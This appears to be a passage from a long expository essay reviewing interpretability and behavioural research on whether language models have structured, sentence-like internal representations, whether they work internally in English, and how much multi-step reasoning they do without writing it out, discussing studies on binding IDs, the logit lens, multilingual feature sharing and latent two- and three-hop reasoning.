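People may not pass this test either. Lupyan (2023) argues in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?* that human cognition fits poorly with discrete constituents, role-filler independence and logical operators. If so, a model without these features may lack a language of thought and still be fairly similar to a person.

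### Who lives in Bangkok

The most direct evidence on the first few marks comes from a small task. A model reads that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, and then has to name the city Bob lives in. It could have learned in training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but not that this Bob lives there, so the link between Bob and Thailand has to be somewhere in its activations.

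Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model attaches a matching tag, which they call a binding ID, to each person and that person's country. The tags are vectors, and the model simply adds them:

$$\text{Alice}+b_1,\quad \text{France}+c_1,\quad \text{Bob}+b_2,\quad \text{Thailand}+c_2$$

Here each name stands for the vector that represents it. The two halves of the first tag are $b_1$ and $c_1$, and those of the second are $b_2$ and $c_2$. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches his.

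Addition works here, though it failed for Ann and Bo, because the transformer keeps Alice and her tag in one column and Bob and his tag in another, and never adds all four vectors together. So a transformer can avoid much of the problem that Smolensky's matrices solve.

To test the proposal, Feng and Steinhardt subtracted the activation at the first country from the activation at the second, and averaged the result over 500 samples. The particular countries average out, which leaves roughly $c_2 - c_1$. They then added this vector to the activation at "France" and subtracted it from the activation at "Thailand". This should swap the tags without changing the countries, so the model should place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris.

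It did, and in a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, accuracy measured against the original facts fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Exchanging the tags on the people had the same effect. Exchanging both sets of tags cancelled out the changes, and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. These results are evidence at the fifth level of Shi and colleagues' six-level scale, because the intervention changed behaviour through the claimed route.

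The tags also carried over from one subject to another. On a task with three people and three countries, where guessing would give 33% accuracy, the model scored 88% when Feng and Steinhardt replaced its tags with averages from the same task. It scored 80% with tags from a task about fruit, 71% with tags from one about coloured shapes, and 47% with tags from one with longer biographical descriptions. The method worked on every sufficiently large model they tried from two families, and it worked better on larger models.

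This is good evidence for a kind of role-filler independence, since either a country or its tag can change without the other changing. The evidence for discrete constituents is more mixed, because the tags are points in a continuous space and can be nearly identical, unlike the letters *x* and *y* in algebra. When Feng and Steinhardt moved two tags close together, the model could no longer distinguish the pairs, and accuracy fell to about 50%.

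The evidence is weaker still for predicate–argument structure. A tag marks which pair something belongs to, but not who does what to whom. Each pair consisted of a person and a country, so the model could tell which one lived in the other without any marking of roles. The systematicity argument is about sentences like "Ann loves Bo", where both are people, and these experiments don't show how a model tells who loves whom.

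Later work has made the mechanism look more complicated. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found a subspace of the activations that mainly encodes the order in which things appear in the text, and showed that changing it affects which attribute the model assigns to which entity. The tags may therefore partly encode order, such as "first" and "second". *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on ten tasks and found that retrieval by position worked for items near the beginning or end of the context but became unreliable in the middle.

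The models made up for this in two ways. One is lexical, where a model asked who loves pie can find the right person through the word "pie" itself. The other is what *Mixing Mechanisms* calls reflexive retrieval, in which a pointer leads directly to the answer. A conventional computer program looks up the twentieth of forty variables by the same method as the first and just as reliably, whereas the language models do something similar by combining several methods, none of which is reliable everywhere. Feng and Steinhardt had themselves found a question-answering task in which the model used a mechanism other than tags.

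### Learning what "wudsy" means

Logical operators are harder to find by changing activations, and the best evidence for them comes from behaviour. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, reused an experiment in which people had to work out the meaning of a made-up word such as "wudsy". Participants saw sets of one to five objects that differed in size, colour and shape. For each set, they picked out the objects they thought were wudsy and then learned the right answers. After 25 sets, they had judged about 75 objects.

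Of the 112 rules, 34 needed only operators such as "and", "or" and "not", as in "circle or blue". The other 78 depended on the other objects in the set, as in "the only blue object" or "same shape as a yellow object", and logicians would write them with quantifiers ("for all" and "there exists"). The language models read descriptions such as "medium blue rectangle" instead of seeing pictures. The comparison was a symbolic model, a program with built-in logical operators that searches for probable rules. Accuracy on the last quarter of the objects was as follows.

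| | Rules with simple operators | Rules with quantifiers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 96.9% | 78.4% |
| Symbolic model | 99.4% | 88.1% |

In a second experiment, GPT-4 also had to state its rule. Its labels agreed with its stated rule 96.3% of the time for the simple operators, and Loo and colleagues conclude that the labels and the rule probably come from the same underlying representation. But they instructed GPT-4 to explain the rule before giving the labels, so the labels may agree with the rule because GPT-4 had just written it down. In that case, the logical structure was in the text. Accuracy also fell from 98.7% to 93.4% when GPT-4 had to state a rule, which could mean that the words didn't fully capture how it had chosen labels without them.

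The stated rules tended to be long lists. When the true rule was "circle or blue", GPT-4 gave "blue or (yellow or green circle)", which is clumsy but equivalent. It ended up with an equivalent rule in 44.1% of the simple cases, compared with 82.4% for the symbolic model. It never did so for rules with quantifiers. When the true rule was "one of the smallest", it gave a list of sizes and shapes that fitted only 35% of the objects it had seen. These models are fairly old, so their failures are weak evidence of what current models can learn.

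For the third experiment, Loo and colleagues adjusted about 2% of the parameters of Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google, to match people's answers. On new sequences of objects, it accounted for 84.8% of the variation in people's answers, a better fit than the symbolic model's. It tended to make the same mistakes as people at the same points. A version trained on the correct labels was more accurate but accounted for only 57.6% of the variation, so the close fit wasn't just a result of getting the rules right.

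The fourth experiment bears most directly on structure. The researchers repeated the training with 20 of the rules left out, and the model fitted people's answers to those 20 about as well as before. Most of the missing rules shared components with rules it had seen. For instance, it could have learned something about "circle or not blue, but not both" from "circle or blue, but not both". The training made almost no difference on two further rules about which colour was in the majority or minority, an idea that none of the 112 rules used. These results are roughly what we would expect if the model were combining reusable parts, and they are hard to explain if it had learned a separate trick for each rule.

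Loo and colleagues also consider the objection that language models merely implement a symbolic language of thought. The language models fitted people's behaviour better than the symbolic model did and produced different rules, so they probably don't implement that particular model. They could still implement a language of thought with different operators or a different search method, and Loo and colleagues say they can't tell which of the two differs. If having logical concepts is part of having a language of thought, Loo and colleagues think some language models qualify. But behaviour alone can't establish this, because a model that outputs "or" may internally use something that only resembles "or".

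### Inference or association

Even if a model has sentence-like representations, it might not reason with them. It might only associate one with another, as many people think of pepper when they think of salt. That association would be no more logical if both thoughts were complete sentences. Several philosophers have recently argued about whether language models do more than associate.

Stoljar and Zhang (2024) argue that language models don't think at all. They claim that if a language model did think, it would be rational, meaning that most of its inferences would be correct. But they also claim that its premises would be about statistical patterns in English words, which don't support conclusions about the world, so it would not be rational.

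Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) reject the first premise in *How LLMs Might Think*. A student whose inference is marked wrong has still made an inference, so even a hopelessly irrational reasoner is thinking. The experiments on binding make the second premise look doubtful too. The model has a state that pairs this Alice with France and uses it to answer, even though nothing in the statistics of English pairs them.

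Gottlieb and colleagues then propose that if language models think, they probably think only by association. To tell association from inference, they look at what can change a transition from one thought to the next. Someone who once threw up after eating lutefisk may feel sick at the smell of it for years, even after learning that the fish had been poisoned. An association like this weakens only if one of the two things repeatedly occurs without the other (extinction) or if one of them acquires the opposite emotional charge (counterconditioning). An inference, by contrast, should change in response to reasons.

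They then consider the ways of changing what a language model does:

- Further training on text is a form of extinction. If a model has learned to follow "sleep" with "furiously", it will stop after reading enough text in which other words follow.
- Training on human ratings is a form of counterconditioning, because low scores discourage a response.
- Settings such as temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, don't act on any particular transition.
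- Talking to the model looks like giving it reasons. But the model's parameters stay fixed during a conversation, and Gottlieb and colleagues hold that a model's beliefs, if it has any, depend on its parameters. So nothing anyone says to it can become a belief, and what it doesn't believe can't be its reason for anything.

The argument depends almost entirely on the last of these. They grant that learning within a prompt doesn't look much like association. A model given that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7 can work out that 4 goes with 9. Their reply depends on beliefs being stored in the parameters, but they also say that thoughts include passing judgements as well as standing beliefs. People often reason from things they have just heard and will soon forget. When a model is told that Bob lives in Thailand, it holds this in its activations and answers accordingly, and it isn't clear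 why that couldn't be a reason for its answer.

Gottlieb and colleagues also cite studies that found no variable binding in transformers and only limited systematicity. Feng and Steinhardt's results suggest otherwise, at least for simple facts. But Gottlieb and colleagues are right that structured representations aren't enough, and that the steps between them must also depend on the structure, as Fodor and Pylyshyn required. Exchanging the tags shows that looking up a fact does depend on structure. The binding experiments don't address the much harder question of whether a longer chain of silent inference does too.

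### What training on language adds

Rothschild claims that training on language lets systems reason across many domains, combining information about, say, physical objects, numbers and other people's goals in a single inference. This claim concerns inferential promiscuity more than the format of inner states. In one informal example, GPT-4 correctly predicted that a roll of toilet paper on a table with one short leg would move towards the lower side. Rothschild takes the success of such systems as support for Daniel Dennett's speculation that adding language to a mind transforms it, and suggests that language may have evolved partly to be useful for thinking as well as for talking.

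Another possible explanation is that the models benefited more from the content of their training text than from its sentence form. The people who wrote that text were already reasoning about tables and toilet paper.

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) take the other side in the debate about people, arguing that human language is mainly a tool for communication and that people can still reason after brain damage has destroyed most of their language. This is compatible with much of what Rothschild says about machines, because a child has eyes, hands and a long evolutionary history to learn from, whereas the first language models had only text. Rothschild accepts that it remains open how far language shapes human abilities.

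## Whether the internal representations belong to a human language

Many large language models learned mainly from English text, but people also write to them in Estonian, Thai and Swahili. A model's middle layers might work in the language of the prompt, in English, or in a form that all languages share. If they work in English, the model thinks in a human language in a fairly literal sense, even when it writes nothing down. A shared form would be closer to Fodor's inner language, although being shared wouldn't by itself show that it has the structure of sentences.

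The usual case for English is the pivot hypothesis. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) summarises it as the idea that models internally translate into English, reason in English and translate back.

### The logit lens

Most of the evidence for a pivot comes from the logit lens, a technique from 2020. A transformer normally turns only its last activation into a prediction, and the logit lens does the same with an earlier one:

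1. Run the model on a prompt and save the activation $h_\ell$ at the last position after some middle layer $\ell$.
2. Put it through the usual output step (normalisation, the matrix $W_U$ and softmax) as if it were the last layer's activation $h_L$.
3. Read off the likeliest tokens.

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) applied this to Llama-2, Meta's family of models. One prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then gave "fleur" with a blank for the Chinese. The final layer correctly produced 花, but in the middle layers the most likely token was "flower", even though the prompt contained no English.

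The lens is biased towards finding words because it can't return anything else. Softmax probabilities always add up to 100%, so even a meaningless vector has a most likely token (though readers should be wary if the probabilities are spread almost evenly). The lens also misses any part of the activation at right angles to all the token vectors, even if later layers use it.

A made-up model shows how misleading this can be. Suppose each of its activations consists of three numbers: how strongly the idea of a flower is present, the language (positive for Chinese, negative for English), and something unrelated to the next word. The vocabulary has two tokens, and $W_U$ gives "flower" the row (3, −1, 0) and 花 the row (1, 1, 0). The English word is linked more strongly to the idea because the model was trained on far more English.

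Suppose a middle activation is (1, 0, 5), which is neutral between the languages. The scores are 3 for "flower" and 1 for 花, so the lens gives "flower" 88%. If a later layer adds 2 to the language number, the scores become 1 and 3, and 花 gets 88%. An observer using the logit lens would wrongly conclude that the model had represented the English word and then translated it. The lens also doesn't show the 5, which might matter a great deal to later layers.

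The logit lens also assumes that middle layers use the same directions for the same words as the last layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that this assumption often fails. For some models, including the multilingual BLOOM, the logit lens didn't produce plausible predictions. The tuned lens is meant to fix this with a trained correction for each layer.

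### Llama-2's detour through English

English made up 89.7% of Llama-2's training text, and Chinese 0.13%. Wendler and colleagues chose Chinese words that are a single token and have a single-token English equivalent, so that they could directly compare the probabilities of the two words. The model had to translate a word, repeat a word, or fill in a missing word in a sentence.

In the largest Llama-2, which has 80 layers, translation into Chinese went through three phases. For the first 40 layers, the lens spread probability nearly evenly over the whole vocabulary. From layer 41 to layer 70 it strongly favoured the English word, and in the last ten layers it favoured the Chinese word instead. The smaller models followed the same pattern. The English phase was less clear when the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, as the probability of the Chinese word rose alongside that of the English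 word.

Wendler and colleagues concluded that Llama-2 works in a space of concepts that lies closer to English than to other languages, much as in the made-up model above. People often cite this work as evidence for a stronger claim, that the model thinks in English. But the paper also measured how closely the activations lined up with token vectors in general. The alignment stayed low throughout the English phase and rose only when Chinese replaced English, so most of what the middle layers held wasn't about the next word.

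### The semantic hub

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, extended this idea beyond languages. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that one region of the brain integrates information from the different senses. They hypothesized that a model places inputs with similar meanings near each other in its middle layers, whether they are Chinese sentences, sums, code or pictures, and that this space can be partly read in the dominant language of the training text.

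Before using the logit lens, one study compared activations on 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences. A sentence's activations were more similar to those of its translation than to those of an unrelated sentence, most clearly in the middle layers. This was also true of BLOOM, whose training text has no dominant language.

They then gave Llama-3 the beginnings of 1,000 Chinese passages and used the logit lens to compare the next Chinese token with its English translation. The English token was more likely from about layer 17 until just before the end. In Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese, Chinese dominated for a stage when the model processed English text, so English itself is not special. No language clearly dominated in BLOOM, but this is weak evidence because the lens works badly on that model.

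Wu and colleagues also tested whether the shared space affects what models write. While a Llama model was completing sums such as "4=1+3", they added a vector just before the 3, computed from English number words, that should lower the next number by one. When they made the vector strong enough, the model wrote the lower number and then added the missing 1, as in "4=1+2+1", in more than 90% of cases. The model had apparently used the altered number in the rest of the calculation, since a bias towards printing "2" alone wouldn't explain the added 1.

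### The case that English does more

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue for a stronger role for English. Earlier lens experiments had mostly looked at single words in artificial prompts, so Schut et al. had four models write whole sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. For each word, they decoded the activations and checked whether its English equivalent appeared.

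In Mandarin, it did so for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, which its developers had trained on 23 languages. Nouns and verbs often had an English stage. In Llama and Aya, small grammatical words mostly didn't. When Llama wrote about a boat on a lake in French, for instance, "eau", "lac" and "soleil" passed through English but "du" and "le" did not. (Some apparent cases in other languages are just shared spellings, such as "water" in Dutch.)

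They also tried to make models write about chosen topics by adding vectors for those topics. Vectors from English text worked best, even better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. If the space were universal, they argue, vectors from every language should work equally well.

This doesn't quite follow. A model that has read far more English may represent a concept more cleanly when given the English word, in which case the English vector would be a better estimate of a representation that all the languages share. The advantage also isn't consistent. When Wu and colleagues steered Llama-3 towards positive or negative text in Spanish and Chinese, English vectors worked about as well as vectors from the language of the text.

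### Changing the language without the concept

If a model represents language and concept separately, it should be possible to change one without changing the other. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, using activation patching in the smallest Llama-2. One prompt asked for an Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the other asked for a Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". They copied the activation at the end of the book prompt into the same position in the lemon prompt, one layer at a time.

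| Layer of the patch | Likeliest output | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 ("lemon" in Chinese) | Nothing |
| 12–16 | "limone" ("lemon" in Italian) | The language |
| 17–31 | "libro" ("book" in Italian) | The language and the concept |

The end of the prompt therefore encodes the output language before it encodes the concept. To change only the concept, the researchers instead patched the position of the word "lemon", and the model answered with the Chinese word for "book".

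They then averaged the activations for "book" from prompts in five input languages and put the average into the French-to-Chinese prompt. This made the model more likely to give the right Chinese word. If every language had its own version of the concept, averaging should have blurred them together and made the translation worse. Averaging over different prompts with the same pair of languages didn't help in this way, so the gain didn't come simply from averaging out random noise. One explanation is that words have different additional meanings in different languages, and the average keeps the meaning they share. Averaging across languages also helped in the other models they tested, including Aya.

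Researchers at Anthropic found a similar division in a 2025 study of the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and traced which features led to the answer. Many of the same features for smallness and oppositeness were active in all three languages, while separate features tracked the language of the prompt.

When researchers replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of the prompt it was answering. Replacing the features for smallness with features for heat made it give the opposite of "hot", again in the right language, and replacing the language features changed only the language of the answer. The synonym replacement needed about six times the features' normal strength, so the features probably capture only part of the mechanism.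 English still had a privileged place, because the shared features for largeness often had stronger direct connections to English output words than to French or Chinese ones. The languages shared the most features in the middle layers, and Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did.

### What would separate the two readings

The evidence could mean that the middle layers work in English, or that they use a language-neutral space that happens to lie nearest to English. In either case, the logit lens would show English words.

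The averaging experiment is evidence against a separate space for each language, but it doesn't rule out English as the working language. If the model turned "Buch", "libro" and "книга" all into the English "book", their average would also be the English "book", and the model could still translate it.

A better test would use distinctions that English words don't make. French has "printemps" for the season and "ressort" for the metal coil, and Chinese also has separate words, but English uses "spring" for both. A model that translated from French to Chinese through the English word should sometimes confuse the two meanings. This ambiguity wouldn't affect a model that used a language-neutral space. However, a model that never confused them could still be using an English representation that also recorded the sense. Another test would remove whatever marks the middle activations as English.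 If the model works in English, its translation from French to Chinese should get much worse. Otherwise, only the lens reading should change. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that they used only simple concepts, not ones like the German "Waldeinsamkeit", a feeling of solitude in the woods.

*Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) comes closest to separating the two. Qian and Scherrer found passages that Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, handled well in one language and badly in another. They copied the activation at the end of the prompt from the successful run into the unsuccessful one. As a control, they copied in an activation from a run on a different passage.

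When the good run was translating into English, patching layer 15 or 16 switched most outputs to English. An activation from the wrong passage worked just as well, so this signal carried no content. Content began to transfer at layer 17, where patching raised accuracy on multiple-choice reading questions to 71%, from 22% at layer 16. With an activation from the wrong passage, accuracy never rose much above the 25% expected from guessing. Patching switched outputs to a particular language other than English only around layer 24. The order was the same in two other models.

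This order, with English first and the target language last, fits a weak version of the pivot. But the English signal was the same for every passage, and adding a single direction was enough to produce it. The signal therefore looks more like a default for the output than the form in which the model represents the content.

The answer depends heavily on the method used to read the activations. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied three methods to the same activations and got different results. The raw logit lens found the most English. The tuned lens favoured the languages of the task, as did a method that identifies which language's typical activations a vector most resembles, without decoding it into words. The tuned lens isn't neutral either, because it is trained to predict the model's final output and so could hide a real English stage.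 Wendler and colleagues had avoided it for that reason.

These results fit the idea that models work in a language-neutral space biased towards English better than the idea that they work in English itself. How strong the bias is depends on the model. In translation tests by Bayazit and colleagues, English competed strongly with the target language in Llama-2 but much less in Apertus, a more multilingual model.

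### Solving the same problems in eleven languages

Translating "lemon" involves little reasoning, so the pattern also needs testing on problems with several steps. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied latent reasoning, multi-step inference that happens in activations without appearing in the text. They tested three reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on 250 school-level maths problems in 11 languages and on a set of much harder competition problems.

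They made each model reason in the language of the question, cut the reasoning off at various points and asked for an answer immediately. A correct answer that hadn't yet appeared in the visible text counted as a sign of latent reasoning. Their score is

$$\int_0^1 a(r)\,\big(1-g(r)\big)\,dr$$

where $r$ is the fraction of the reasoning that the model could see, $a(r)$ is its accuracy, and $g(r)$ is the share of its correct answers that the visible text already contained. If it got 60% right after seeing 30% of the reasoning, and a quarter of those answers were already in the text, that point would contribute 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. The largest model scored as follows.

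| Language | School problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| German | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| Thai | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Chinese | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Swahili | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Telugu | 0.30 | 0.00 |

Liu and colleagues read too much into the results on school problems when they suggest that the written reasoning mainly brings out an answer the model has already computed. A correct answer raises the score even when the visible text already contains all the working except the last step. The clearest evidence comes from answers with no written reasoning, where accuracy was only around 20% in English, French and Chinese.

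Some of these correct answers came from memory. Liu and colleagues took the problems that the models had solved without reasoning and changed one number in each. For about 30% of them, at least one of ten attempts still gave the old answer. The share answered from memory is somewhat lower, since about a tenth of the changes left the answer the same. A low score can also be misleading. A model trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.11 on the school problems in English, largely because it wrote the right answer early and then kept writing.

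Researchers used the logit lens to track the correct answer's rank from layer to layer and test whether the languages share a mechanism. The rank changed in a very similar way in every language. This is decent evidence that the layers do similar work in each language, but it can't show that the work is done in English, because the answers were numerals, which were the same in every language.

They also found that activations for German, Russian and Chinese were closer to English activations than those for Telugu or Japanese were, and concluded that latent reasoning follows an English-centred path. But similarity is symmetric, so German and English activations would also be close if the model had learned a neutral space that worked well for all the languages it knew best.

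### Switching languages in the written reasoning

The language of the written reasoning is much easier to observe, and it often isn't the language of the question. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) examined s1, a model that had learned to reason from English examples. For questions in each of the four languages studied, at least 92.5% of the sentences in its reasoning were entirely in English. When s1 mixed languages, it usually quoted a phrase from the question and then discussed it in English.

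This preference can be very strong. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) studied agents that use software tools to carry out tasks, and found that they translated tasks into English and planned in it. When told to reason in the task's language, they complied less than 1% of the time. Removing the translation tool made the behaviour of the three models that relied on it most less consistent across languages, so the English text had some effect on their behaviour. But the preference needn't reflect an inability to reason in other languages. Liu and colleagues reliably got their models to do so by starting the reasoning with a few words in the desired language.

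Other models switch languages partway through their reasoning. According to *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), this is most common when the question is in neither English nor Chinese, and it happens more often as questions get harder. The mix of languages in the text also mirrors the mix in the models' internal representations, but some match is expected because those representations produce the text.

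*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) traced switching between English and Chinese to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Forcing a model to stay in one language lowered its accuracy by 5.6 percentage points on 500 maths problems. Part of the loss could come from the constraint itself, which sometimes forces the model to write a less likely token. However, the researchers trained a probe to predict which switches would help, and the model did better when the probe guided its switching than when it stayed in one language.

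The study calls switching between English and Chinese a deliberate strategy. A simpler explanation is that training rewarded correct answers, some switches made correct answers more likely, and the reward did not favour staying in one language. A bilingual reader can still follow the mixed text, so switching is a much smaller obstacle to reading a model's reasoning than a private code would be.

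## How much reasoning happens before anything is written

Translating a word or looking up where Bob lives takes one or two steps. If a model could do only that many in its activations, it would have to write down almost everything else. How much it needs to write down therefore depends largely on how many steps it can do without writing.

Counting the steps is difficult because a model can reach a correct answer without taking them. For example, the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" should continue with "Austin". The model might reproduce the sentence from its training data, link "Dallas" to "Austin" because the two names often appear together, or just favour well-known capitals. Or it might get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Only the last of these is latent reasoning, in which the model computes $b = f(a)$ and then $c = g(b)$, where $a$ is Dallas,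 $b$ is Texas and $c$ is Austin, while a shortcut goes straight from $a$ to $c$.

Researchers can tell the difference by finding $b$ inside the model and changing it, or by asking questions that are unlikely to have a shortcut.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the same study that tested it on opposites in three languages. Neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network, the replacement model, which substitutes 30 million features for Haiku's feed-forward layers, with only a few features active at a time. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph, which shows how features strengthen or weaken one another to produce the answer.

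In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas strengthened features for Texas, and the word "capital" strengthened features that favour naming a capital. Together, the Texas features and the capital-naming features favoured "Austin".

The researchers then tested this account by changing activations in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly changed the features for naming a capital, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. When the researchers suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku's answer was no longer a capital.

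In the best-known test, researchers replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt and identified the features that represented California. They then substituted these for the Texas features in the original prompt, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". If Haiku had relied only on a link from Dallas to Austin, the swap would not have produced California's capital. Some replacements that weren't US states also worked, but they required a stronger intervention.

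The graph also contained direct links from Dallas to Austin, so Haiku was using a shortcut and a two-step route at the same time, and both led to the same answer. Even for a question this simple, it may be wrong to describe the model as only reasoning or only taking a shortcut.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

The second circuit concerns a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected Haiku to improvise until the last word and only then look for one that rhymed and made sense.

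Those features also helped produce the words in between, including "like", which sets up a comparison with a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The intervention changed the rhyme only when they applied it at the line break.

They also tried to impose rhymes by adding features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, the next line ended with the chosen word 70% of the time. After a line about moonlight, for instance, Haiku described a meadow's "verdant green" instead of a peaceful night. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a later experiment in which Anthropic researchers used a different tool to change the plan from "rabbit" to "mouse". The line then ended in "mouse" about half the time.

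A model can form a plan and follow it over several words without writing it down. This doesn't require a long chain of inference in any one forward pass, because later positions can read the plan from the column at the line break. Such planning may not be universal. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, though their tools could have missed some.

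### Adding 36 and 59

The third circuit adds two-digit numbers. Children learn to add the ones, carry if necessary, and then add the tens. For 36 + 59, Haiku used two routes in parallel:

- On the rough route, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92.
- On the exact route, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

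The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct. Neither route is enough by itself.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method, including the carried 1. They traced the features behind its answer in that conversation too, and found the same two routes. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately, since it could learn to explain it by imitating people's explanations in its training text.

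The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The journal's volume number goes up by one each year, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The new last digit matches 9 + 9 = 18, which is hard to explain if the model was simply recalling the citation.

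Given (4 + 5) × 3, Haiku also answered 27 without first writing the sum. The features for 4 + 5 pushed it towards writing "9", but features for the rest of the expression led it to multiply the 9 by 3 instead. Like the Dallas question, this takes two steps in sequence. Adding 36 and 59 mostly involves steps done in parallel, and a transformer can do many steps in parallel much more easily than many in sequence.

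### How far to trust the circuits

The replacement model only approximates Haiku's activations, so the researchers added uninterpretable "error nodes" to each graph to make up the difference. The model also copies Haiku's attention patterns without explaining them. If an important step depends on which tokens Haiku attends to, the graph won't show it. This happened in the test on opposites, where the link from "opposite" to "large" seemed to run through attention.

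Šekrst and Geld add that two mechanisms can give the same outputs in every test and still work differently inside. A feature labelled "Texas" belongs to the replacement model, and Haiku may not contain a matching part. They still treat the Dallas swap as the best available standard of evidence, because the researchers read the result from Haiku's own output. If the graph had been badly wrong, Haiku would probably not have answered "Sacramento".

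Some of the other checks are weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers hold the activations fixed up to a chosen layer when they intervene. Any effect on features before that layer is therefore guaranteed to match the graph's direct connections. Effects on the final answer are not guaranteed to match, and Lindsey and colleagues consider them the most important evidence.

The examples were also selected from the method's successes. It gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts it was tried on, and even then it explained only a small part of what the model was doing. The three circuits are therefore good evidence that latent reasoning occurs, but they provide little evidence about how common or extensive it is.

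### Questions without shortcuts

Measuring how much a model reasons before it writes anything requires many questions, and the main difficulty is making sure that the model can't answer them by association. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. This is a two-hop question, because it joins two facts through an intermediate answer. A model could find the year, 1984, and then the host. But it could also answer "the United States" because it has often seen that country mentioned near the actor's name.

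Yang and colleagues removed any question whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. On the remaining questions, the best models combined the facts about 80% of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year. The filter can't be perfect, because developers rarely publish their training text.

Biran and colleagues had suggested one reason for such failures in *Hopping Too Late* (2024). A model finds the intermediate answer partway up its layers and only then begins the second hop. If the computation has already passed the layers that hold the second fact, the model can't combine the two facts, even though it stores both. Writing the intermediate answer down avoids the problem, because the model then processes that answer from the bottom layer up.

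In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Balesni and colleagues trained models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, so that the models could not have already read the answers in their training text. Suppose a model learns that the favourite city of an invented woman called Mira is Lisbon, and it already knows that the Tagus flows through Lisbon. If it can immediately name the river in Mira's favourite city, it must have combined the two facts, because nothing it had read linked Mira to the Tagus.

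The models could correctly answer questions of this type when one fact was invented and the other was real, but they failed when both were invented. The success is strong evidence of latent reasoning. The failure is harder to interpret, because a model may store a fact learned in brief extra training differently from one that appeared in thousands of documents.

That is a reason to test models on real facts, as long as the combinations are unusual enough. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt did this in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*. One two-hop question asks which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86 and element 86 is radon, but few texts are likely to mention the two together. A three-hop question asks for the state flower of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union equals Pushkin's age at death.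 Pushkin died at 37, Nebraska was the 37th state to join, and its state flower is goldenrod.

Greenblatt took several precautions against false successes. Both the final and the intermediate answers varied enough that always guessing the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time. No question used the same kind of step twice, which ruled out questions such as "Which element has the same atomic number as oxygen?" Greenblatt also avoided steps that might require no reasoning, such as identifying "the 17th US president" as Andrew Johnson, a description so common that a model may treat it as another name for him.

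The models had to answer without writing anything first. GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and the other two are newer models from Anthropic and Google.

| | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

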